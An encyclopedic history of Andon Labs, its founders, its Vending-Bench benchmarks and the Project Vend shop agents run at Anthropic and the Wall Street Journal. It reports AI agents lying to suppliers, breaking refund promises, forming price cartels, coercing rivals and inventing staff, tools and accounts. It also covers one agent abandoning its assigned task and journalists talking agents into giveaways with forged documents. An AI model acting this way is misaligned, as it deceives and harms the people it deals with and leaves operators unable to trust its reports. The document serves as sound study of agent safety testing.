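# Andon Labs: its founders and its history from 2023 to 2026

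## From Vectorview to Andon Labs: the founders and Y Combinator, 2023 to 2024

Andon Labs is a small company in San Francisco and Stockholm that tests what AI agents do when they run a business. Two Swedes, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, lead it. It became known for having a language model run a vending machine, first in a simulation and later in an office of Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes Claude. The company began in 2023 as Vectorview, with an idea that failed, and then turned to selling safety tests to AI laboratories. Its goal is now the "Safe Autonomous Organization," one that AI agents run and that is safe without constant human approval, according to *Andon Labs*, its entry in the directory of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it.

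An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account to pursue a goal over many steps. At each step, the model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then picks an action. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and reports the result, and the model picks the next one. One mistake can therefore lead to others. For example, an agent that misreads its bank balance can go on to order stock with money it does not have.

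An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed rules and scoring, so that anyone can compare models. Vectorview's early business was dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, whether or not it would. AI laboratories want to know this before they release a model.

### What Y Combinator gives and what it takes

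Y Combinator invests in very young companies and coaches them in batches for three months. According to Y Combinator's *What Happens at YC*, its partners hold group sessions with the founders every two weeks and meet them individually as often as the founders want. Founders also get access to companies from earlier batches, and startups often find their first 40 to 50 paying customers among them. The programme leads up to Demo Day, when the founders present their companies to selected investors and journalists.

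In exchange, Y Combinator takes a share of the company. It invests $500,000 in every startup it accepts, in two parts, as Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal*. Both parts use a safe, or "simple agreement for future equity", a contract Y Combinator devised in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares when the company first sells stock at a fixed price. The first part, $125,000, buys 7 percent of the company, valuing it at just under $1.8 million.

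The other $375,000 has a "most favoured nation" clause instead of a fixed price. The clause gives Y Combinator the best terms that the startup grants to any other safe investor between the start of the batch and that first priced sale. The main term is usually a valuation cap, the highest company value at which an investor's money turns into shares. In Nathoo's example, the next investors accept a cap of $15 million, so the $375,000 becomes 2.5 percent of the company. That brings Y Combinator's total to 9.5 percent before the new shares dilute it. A cap of $7.5 million would make the $375,000 worth 5 percent, and a cap of $30 million would make it worth 1.25 percent. Founders in demand with other investors can get a higher cap and therefore give up less. Y Combinator also has the right to invest in later rounds, and it charges no fees.

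These terms, which Geoff Ralston announced on Y Combinator's blog in January 2022, applied to Vectorview's batch, Winter 2024. The University of Waterloo's *Four Waterloo founded startups earn 2 million seed funding* gives the amount as $500,000 for each accepted startup. Tan (2024), in *Meet the YC Winter 2024 Batch*, counted 260 companies out of more than 27,000 applications, an acceptance rate just under 1 percent. At least half were building on AI in some form, so an AI product alone did not make a startup stand out when Demo Day opened on 3 April 2024.

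### Two founders, or three

Petersson and Backlund went to the same high school in Sweden. In *Reality*, a 2026 episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Petersson remembered Backlund as the boy who could code and who made the school's app. They went to different universities but had always said that they would start a company after graduating, "and that's what we did". Neither names his university or subject in the episode. Petersson has written that he entered Y Combinator "straight from college", so he probably had little or no earlier career. There is no comparable record of what Backlund did between school and the company.

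Y Combinator's directory matches this account only loosely. Vectorview's old address in the directory now leads to the entry for Andon Labs, so the two are one company under successive names. Y Combinator lists the company as founded in 2023 and part of the Winter 2024 batch, with Diana Hu as its partner. The entry shows Petersson, with the job title "Vending machine operator", as the only active founder and does not list Backlund.

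Two sources together make it likely that a third person, Emil Fröberg, helped to found Vectorview. UniHunter, a careers site, lists the founders as Fröberg and Lukas Petersson, but it is unreliable. Its text appears to be machine-written and includes guesses about the company's culture ("likely to be research-oriented"). Weaker but independent evidence comes from Product Hunt, a site where startups show new products. Its page *Emil Fröberg* records that a user of that name voted for a product called Vectorview. These sources do not establish what Fröberg did at the company, or when or why he left, and no first-hand account of either has come to light.

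Backlund's arrival is equally hard to date. He was there by February 2025, when the company published Vending-Bench, the benchmark that he and Petersson wrote. The sources would be consistent if Petersson and Fröberg took Vectorview through Y Combinator, Fröberg left, and Backlund then joined Petersson, his old schoolmate. The podcast version would then be a condensed account of these events. But the directory entry may also be incomplete, and Backlund may have been involved from the start.

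### The first idea and the second

The first product was probably a tool for software developers. The Product Hunt listing for *Vectorview* describes "Google analytics for semantic search apps", a service that showed developers in real time how people used their search systems. Semantic search turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, to match the meaning of a query rather than its exact words. The company's name presumably comes from these vectors. The listing has no date and names no founders, so only the shared name and Fröberg's vote link it to Petersson's company.

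In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson writes that the first idea did not work out and that three weeks later the company was working on something new that brought in revenue. He does not say what the first idea was. In the version he posted on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate on AI safety takes place, he adds that the new work was "AI safety evals". The company still had no product in the usual sense, but it had found one customer it liked and built what that customer needed. People in AI safety had made the introductions that led to this customer, and Petersson attributes their readiness to help to the field's roots in Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The second big customer came through Y Combinator's network.

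On the podcast, Petersson describes at least one slower sale. He says the company built tests it believed in and let Anthropic use them for free, and that payment "took a while". This is consistent with the essay's three weeks if the first customer, whom the essay doesn't name, was not Anthropic. Otherwise, three weeks can hardly be the full time it took to get from a failed idea to a paying client.

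The company was still called Vectorview when it began working on evaluations. In an undated job advert, Vectorview offered the large AI laboratories custom evaluation tasks and a way to "audit dangerous capabilities in the next generation of models". It was recruiting for five posts in Stockholm and San Francisco, from an intern to an engineering manager, and expected its evaluations to appear whenever a company published a new model. Neither the advert nor the directory shows how much later it took the name Andon Labs.

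Petersson writes that revenue "ultimately made fundraising easy", but does not name the investors or give amounts. The only well-supported figure from this period is the $500,000 that Y Combinator invested in every company in the batch. If other investors did compete for Vectorview, the "most favoured nation" clause would have helped the founders, because negotiating a higher cap would have reduced Y Combinator's second stake.

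### Petersson's case for safety startups

Petersson drew a general argument from this experience in an essay. LessWrong's list *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* dates it to 8 January 2025, about nine months after Demo Day. He starts from the belief that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is likely enough within five years that one should act as if it will come. In the company's version, he admits that he may hold this belief partly because he wants to be someone who holds it. The LessWrong version omits this admission.

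In his view, the danger from AI consists of thousands of smaller problems. A few, such as AI-made misinformation, already exist, but most are still to come. He expected a market to form because people pay to solve problems once they are harmed by them, and venture capital exists to fund companies that enter a market early. On LessWrong, he added the precedent of the anti-virus industry, which grew large once personal computers spread in the 1980s.

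The anti-virus precedent only partly supports his argument. People who bought anti-virus software were protecting their own machines. The harms that worry Petersson most would fall on the public, while the main buyers of dangerous-capability tests are the companies that build the models, which pay for other people's safety only as far as they do so out of conviction, to protect their reputation or to comply with the law. Petersson sees a related difficulty in following Y Combinator's best-known maxim, "Make something people want", because a founder can hardly tell whether he has done so when the problem does not exist yet. His answer is to stay flexible and serve a few customers by hand. Vectorview's sales do show that some laboratories would pay for such tests before a disaster forced them to, which supports part of his argument.

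Petersson also thinks the field has too few builders. His evidence, his own trouble hiring them, is thin, though others have made similar appeals. The same list on LessWrong includes a September 2023 call by Marius Hobbhahn for more AI safety organisations and a March 2026 call by Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby for safety startups. Petersson argues that a technical person who cares about safety should found a company rather than join a large laboratory, because a founder is more likely to build something that would not have existed otherwise.

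Petersson had few customers, and most were researchers in laboratories or government. He enjoyed this because he would gladly have had a beer with nearly all of them, but having so few customers is also a commercial problem. Y Combinator tells founders that 100 passionate users are worth more than a million lukewarm ones. Petersson points out that this advice depends on the hundred multiplying later. When they can't, he turns to Y Combinator's advice to charge more. Young companies set prices too low out of fear. A customer who wants the product will haggle before leaving, and a customer for safety tests has no one else to buy from.

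That last step is weak because alternatives did exist. A laboratory can write its own tests, and Petersson himself mentions would-be competitors who share their work freely. A company with only two big customers also depends on both, which gives it a reason to go easy on them when its business is to look for faults in their products. Petersson does not discuss this conflict of interest, although it follows from the small market he describes.

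The most debated part of the essay is its formula that impact equals magnitude times direction. Magnitude is how much a company changes the world, and direction is how far the change is for the better. He thinks most people chase magnitude, while some in AI safety do the reverse and choose work that is beyond reproach but small. He concedes that the main risk in his advice is that fast growth can corrupt a company's direction, either because it struggles to hire only people who share its mission or because it has to give voting power to investors who put profit first. He still calls the cautious choice "the easy way out", because a founder who wants the highest expected impact cannot ignore magnitude.

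Whether growth helps depends on the size of the corruption, as some invented numbers show. Let direction run from −1 to 1. A small company with magnitude 1 and direction 0.9 has an impact of 0.9. If it grows tenfold and its direction falls to 0.2, its impact rises to 2, and Petersson is right. If its direction falls to −0.1 instead, its impact is −1, and it would have done better to stay small. A founder can't predict from the formula alone how far direction will fall.

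Petersson tries to fill that gap with an intuition, which he calls uninformed, that the people who have done the most good prioritized magnitude. A reader of *AI Safety as a YC Startup* replied on LessWrong that this looks only at the winners, and that the people who did the most harm probably prioritized magnitude even more often. The objection is sound, because any large effect, good or bad, requires magnitude. Looking only at people who did great good therefore cannot establish that pursuing magnitude does more good than harm on average.

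Another commenter, friendlier to startups, doubted that founders face a sliding scale between purpose and profit. The commenter argued that a company's effect depends on the single choice of what to build, and that in the rare case where a real scale exists, "profit incentives will win". Vectorview made that kind of choice when it turned from search analytics to safety tests, before it had much of a business to grow. The comment is less reassuring about what happens later, when investors hold votes.

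As a legal safeguard, a contributor to the discussion of *There should be more alignment driven startups* recommends founding such companies as public benefit corporations, an American legal form whose directors must weigh a stated purpose alongside returns to investors. This protects directors who want to keep to the mission, but it does not change who elects them. In *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*, Kidd plays down a related fear, that AI safety will lose quality if it expands too fast, and suggests strict standards for grants and training programmes. Those standards would keep out weak work but would not reduce the pressure Petersson describes, which comes from a company's own shareholders.

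A test for dangerous capabilities can also help developers increase those capabilities, because it measures their progress and gives them a score to train towards. In a later forum comment, Petersson granted that evaluations are "for sure dual use". He still leaned towards running them because he thought it was better to know, and said that he worried more about people losing control of AI than about people misusing it.

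## Tests for AI laboratories and the Vending-Bench benchmark, 2024 to 2026

### Private tests, then a public one

Anthropic used Andon Labs' tests for free at first and later paid for them. Petersson told Latent Space that the tests reached Anthropic through a server the founders set up. He doubts that this is the best approach for others to copy.

Backlund describes the tests as dangerous-capability evaluations and says the company published none of them. Petersson's one example of such a test is checking whether a model can make working copies of itself. Neither founder has said which Claude models the company tested, what it found, how much Anthropic paid or when. The best evidence of the tests' quality is that Anthropic paid for something it had been getting for free, and was still working with the company in 2025.

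In early 2025 the founders wanted a public benchmark. People had begun to talk about billion-dollar companies with one employee, and even companies with none. Backlund says the founders therefore decided to measure how well an agent could run a vending machine, which was probably the simplest business possible.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a more scientific reason. It starts from the puzzle that models did very well on short expert problems yet had not taken over much ordinary work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that they lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that extra time helped models far less than it helped people. But METR used hard research tasks, which a model can fail because of their difficulty as well as their length,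 whereas a long series of easy tasks isolates the effect of length.

The benchmark also continued the private safety work, since many scenarios in which AI is dangerous require a system that can acquire money. The paper acknowledges that such a benchmark is dual use.

### How a run works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the vending machine, which has six slots for small items and six for large ones. It can email suppliers, search the web, and check its storage and bank balance. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. The first agent gives it written instructions and can question it afterwards. Each use of a tool takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what sold and which emails came in.

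GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulates the suppliers. When the agent writes to a real wholesaler's address, GPT-4o writes the reply using facts about that wholesaler from the search engine Perplexity. To place an order, the agent must give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number. The goods arrive a few days later.

At each step, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of the record (a token is a word or part of a word). Older text drops out, so the agent has a notepad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which includes money in the bank, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

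For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the daily sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales react to a change in price. For example, a cola might have a reference price of $2.00, daily sales of eight cans and an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent has $440 in the bank and 60 cans that cost $1.00 each, 12 of them in the machine, its net worth is $500.

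It charges $2.50, which is 25 percent above the reference price. If sales fall linearly as the price rises, they drop by 1.5 times 25 percent, or 37.5 percent, from eight cans to five. Multipliers of 1.2 for a Saturday and 1.1 for warm weather raise this to 6.6. Offering too many products can cut sales by up to half, but the selection here is good, so the figure stays at 6.6. The program adds random noise, say −0.3, rounds the result to six, and checks that the machine holds at least six cans. The machine takes in $15, the fee reduces the bank balance to $438, and 54 cans remain, which brings net worth to $507.

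At $2.00, the agent would have made ten sales that day and had a net worth of $508. It can find this out only by trying different prices and comparing days that also differ in weather.

### What the first runs showed

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. These were the leading results, with models that are now long out of date:

| Player | Runs | Mean net worth | Worst net worth | Mean units sold |
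|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human | 1 | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |

The human baseline comes from one person, who had no prior knowledge of the task and played for five hours. That covered 67 simulated days, whereas o3-mini reached day 222, so the models could have more time to build up money. The paper predicts that human results would vary less than model results, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played. This is the participant's guess about their own skill, and testing it would require more players.

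The runs behind these averages were very uneven. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four of its five, but only one of the ten runs ended with more than $500 in the bank. In Sonnet's best run by net worth, it kept ordering new goods when it should have restocked the machine from storage. The score included the growing stock of unsold goods at full cost.

Most collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, though they might come later that day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to stock. The models rarely checked again in the afternoon, as a person would have. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, gave him one second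 to respond and demanded $30,926.50.

The best-known collapse happened in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. After making the usual delivery mistake, Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for an emergency contact, wrote to a nonexistent executive team, and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no option to close it, so the account was still charged the $2 fee.

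Sonnet treated the fee as theft and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report was sent only within the simulation, which had no programmed reply. When the harness prompted Sonnet to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. Its later messages cited the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and then the laws of physics. Sonnet put the stolen funds at $24 and the money still at risk at $476, which was also its worst score.

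The paper argues that a full memory cannot be the only reason the models stopped selling. Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that would not prove that full memory causes collapse, since a model that does little each day fills its memory late and may also stay in business longer. The day counts for Sonnet and Haiku are better evidence. Oddly, Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that the main lesson of the first benchmark was almost that models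 crashed when their context windows were very full. An experiment with GPT-4o mini partly supports him, because the agent did worse with a larger memory.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the dollar score

Almost nobody noticed Vending-Bench when the founders posted about it in February 2025. It spread only around Easter, when a stranger's post about it went viral. The idea behind the benchmark led to Project Vend, in which Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office.

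Andon Labs later replaced the original benchmark with a second version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the changes in its description, *Vending-Bench 2*. Each run now lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries come late or fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts. Backlund says early models "crashed out", while current ones last the whole year.

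Scores have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478.16 until Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017.59 in February 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), now leads the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with $15,514.70. Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,181.87, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76, GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619.37 and Grok 4.6 with $9,047.03.

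A benchmark saturates when good models all score about the same. Petersson says a score in dollars "never saturates", because a model can always make more money, whereas a percentage score cannot go above 100. This is not strictly true in a simulation, because customers will spend only so much in a year. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000. Petersson calls that figure a guess at what a decent human would do and believes the true maximum is higher. GPT-6 Astra has reached about a quarter of the $63,000, so models still have plenty of room to improve.

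Noise can also make scores useless for comparing models, even well below any ceiling. Claude Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard gives error margins of $2,094 and $1,181 respectively, so five runs cannot show which is better. According to the original paper, which was more careful than Petersson's later claim, saturation would come when models consistently exploited the rules of the simulation and their runs varied little.

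It is also hard to decide what a good balance would be. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from the sales records of real vending machines, in which one agent runs 20 machines for 180 days. Four of the five models earned less than a conventional program that orders stock by fixed rules. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, earned about 2.9 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but cost about 80 times as much to run. A large balance can therefore be less than ordinary software would earn, and including the cost of running the models can change their ranking.

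### Lies, refunds and cartels

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They share suppliers, can see one another's stock and can email each other. Andon Labs began to find misconduct in both this version and the solo one. Until early 2026, the founders routinely asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a run contained anything interesting, and usually it did not. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code found lies and price cartels.

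In one case, a simulated customer asked for a refund for a faulty product. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.6 weighed honesty against the cost of the refund. It promised the refund but never paid it. It also tried to coordinate prices with competitors and deceived suppliers about its purchase history.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's abilities, risks and test results at release, devotes a section to Andon Labs. The company had tested an earlier version of the model in the Arena against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and found it "substantially more aggressive" than either. The model turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed it for. Some accounts mix these findings with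 the unpaid refund and the price-fixing, which are findings about Opus 4.6.

The agents' instructions said that only the most profitable would continue operating and that the others would be shut down, which encourages ruthlessness. Petersson reports that agents stopped misbehaving when told that only their ethics counted, and behaved worse when told that they were in a simulation. He compares the simulation case to killing someone in a video game, which worries nobody because the player knows it is a game, but he is not confident that a model will always know the difference. The prompt does not fully explain the misbehavior, because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same instructions as Mythos Preview and did not go as far.

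Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing off a price agreement as "market stabilization". In further simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

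Cheating did not reliably help models win. Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, and GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude. Petersson had told Latent Space that "it's really only Claude" that behaved this way, though he said OpenAI's models might be hiding it better. By July, Claude was no longer the only one. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50 a bottle, then set its own price at $2.14.

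GPT-5.6 Sol won that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (about $7,000) and Kimi K3 (about $3,200), according to the news site TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It links this conduct to a record balance of $11,182, but Opus 5 earned that sum in the solo benchmark, where it had no rivals.

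### Testing a customer's models

Andon Labs' dependence on a few customers already gave it a reason to judge their models leniently, and its vending machines created further ties. Anthropic provided space for the first real machine. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records seven machines by that month, in the offices of AI companies and firms close to them.

Even so, the company's published findings show no sign that Anthropic's money made it lenient. It has criticised Claude models more harshly than any others, and Petersson said publicly that they were moving "in the wrong direction" while OpenAI's were improving. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised Andon Labs' April 2026 finding that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics.

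Anthropic's control over access is a more serious limit. Anthropic says it regrets not giving Andon Labs the final version of Mythos Preview, which it expects to behave at least modestly better than the version tested. Andon Labs could not check this before release. The founders also could not speak freely afterwards, and on the podcast they kept to what the system card already said about the model. Readers therefore have Anthropic's summary of the Mythos tests but no separate account from Andon Labs, which ran them. The private tests of 2024 are even harder to judge, because outsiders cannot know whether any of the results were unfavourable.

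Using Claude Code to search the records also raises a technical concern, because a Claude model may judge another Claude model too leniently. Anthropic tested for this and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded work more leniently when told that a Claude model had produced it. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so the search probably missed little because of it.

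Andon Labs does not appear to have directly addressed the question of its independence. The closest it has come is Petersson's statement that it made the first Vending-Bench "completely independently", and Anthropic also credits Andon Labs alone with developing it. Those statements are about who designed the test, but the conflict of interest comes from payment, access and permission to publish. Outsiders also have few ways to check the scores. Shi and colleagues list Vending-Bench as not open source, and Epoch AI takes its figures from Andon Labs' own leaderboard.

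## The vending machine at Anthropic and the turn to real-world tests, 2025

The simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench could not haggle or ask for something that was not on the shelf. By the end of March 2025, Andon Labs had a real vending machine running, with customers who could do both.

Petersson told Latent Space that the company chooses projects by asking what would be fun, and that the vending machine sounded fun and "maybe also scientifically useful". The founders expected vandals to damage a machine in a public place, so they took the idea to the people they already worked with at Anthropic, who offered them space. Backlund gave another reason in 2026, after the misconduct in Vending-Bench Arena. He said models are good at noticing simulations and may behave differently outside them. The founders may not have had this in mind a year earlier.

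The first version took about three days to build. The founders kept almost all of the benchmark's code and replaced the simulated parts, such as sales. The old code later made the agent hard to restart. They expected the agent to study its sales figures, reorder popular snacks and try new ones. They had not planned for special orders, but customers placed them, and Backlund says most of what the company learned came from those orders.

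### Claudius's first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025. It stood in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where employees were the customers, and the experiment lasted about a month. Andon Labs built the system and charged the agent by the hour to restock it. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge, because the agent's email tool could not reach the outside world.

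The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Petersson remembered it on the podcast as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's account is more likely to be right because it was written within months of the events. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder, and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

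Claudius did some things well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to explain how to make harmful substances. But the shop lost money, though Anthropic gives no total. The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy novelties, and similar metal items. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them, and sold them for less than it had paid.

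Claudius also handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. For a time, it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned a 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

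Petersson thinks this happened because the model had learned to be an assistant. The founders wanted an entrepreneur that would wait to see whether five other people wanted the same thing before acting on a request, but Claudius did what each person asked. A model rewarded in training for satisfying the user tends to grant a request for a lower price, which a shopkeeper has to treat as an opening bid. Anthropic suggests the same cause.

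Eagerness to please accounts for the discounts and the free cube, but Claudius also made mistakes that nobody had talked it into, because it failed to notice when money was at stake. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. An agent eager to please would have said yes, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit, and it kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff refrigerator where it was free.

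On 31 March, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

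Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then worked out that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, but concedes that the set-up was partly deceptive, because Claudius thought it was using email when it was using Slack.

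### Seven machines and a one-dollar Cybertruck

Andon Labs put similar agents in other offices. Petersson says the laboratories liked the machines partly because they got researchers to talk to their own models in unusual situations. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs wrote that its seven machines had served more than 500 people and taken in over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

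People tried to fool the agents several times a day. In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour" and offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying. It later estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

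The report strengthens the founders' explanation, because agents built on other companies' models were just as eager to please. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and stood by the claim when Backlund challenged it. Another, on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, made up four names for a nonexistent pricing team. In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, an agent made something up to satisfy a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models as assistants, so a shared habit is to be expected. But all the agents also used Andon Labs' software, which may have contributed.

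### Seymour Cash

Anthropic and Andon Labs then rebuilt the original shop. A single agent had been handling perhaps ten Slack conversations at once, each about a different order. The new version ran several copies of Claudius in parallel, one for each conversation. The copies shared some memory so that customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published on 18 December, the copies ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse supplier websites, keep records on its customers, and collect payment before it placed an order. A person still had to make the purchases. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

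The shop also got a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Petersson says the founders told it as forcefully as they could to put profit first, because Claudius would not. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also issued three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits as before, and both cost the shop more than discounts.

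According to Backlund, the discipline wore away as Claudius kept explaining that customers were in difficult situations and Seymour kept allowing exceptions. After enough messages, the two held the same view. Sometimes they talked all night, until the messages were about "eternal transcendence". Petersson guesses that a long conversation between two agents fills each one's memory with the other's words, which brings out the helpful assistant underneath both. Anthropic says that Seymour and Claudius were the same model and had the same blind spots. The shop may have started to make money despite having Seymour as its chief executive.

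Before Seymour took up its post as chief executive, Claudius held a vote on what to call the new agent. Petersson recalls that one voter persuaded Claudius that he was talking to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which gave it 164,000 votes. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for the name "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested the original name. Claudius lost track of what the vote was for and announced that Mihir, a human, was the new chief executive. Petersson says Mihir resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control.

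A third agent, Clothius, did better. It designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, many of which sold at a decent profit. Its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it. It even made money on some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and stopped paying others to engrave them. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

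By the end of the year, weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this to procedure. Its staff instructed Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either, which led it to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, but realistic ones. Better prompts also helped, as did customers growing tired of asking for discounts. The model, the tools, the instructions and the customers' behaviour all changed over the same months, so the figures don't measure how much each contributed.

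Claudius and Seymour still handled unusual situations poorly. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, and Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

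### The Wall Street Journal's free-for-all

After Anthropic's staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company looked for new people to try it and installed a machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. The results became public in December 2025. The dollar figures here come from *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Wilkins's retelling of the Journal's story on the technology site Futurism. Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

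At first, Claudius was firm, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, sent about 140 messages to persuade Claudius to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours in which everything was free. A colleague then convinced it that charging for goods broke the Journal's rules, and prices stayed at zero. Claudius later ordered the PlayStation, wine and a live fish.

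Seymour stopped the giveaway. Long responded with forged documents in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making. Seymour argued for a while, then gave in. The organisers ended the test after three weeks, with Claudius about $1,000 in debt. If that means a balance $1,000 below zero, the business lost about $2,000 in the newsroom, including its starting money.

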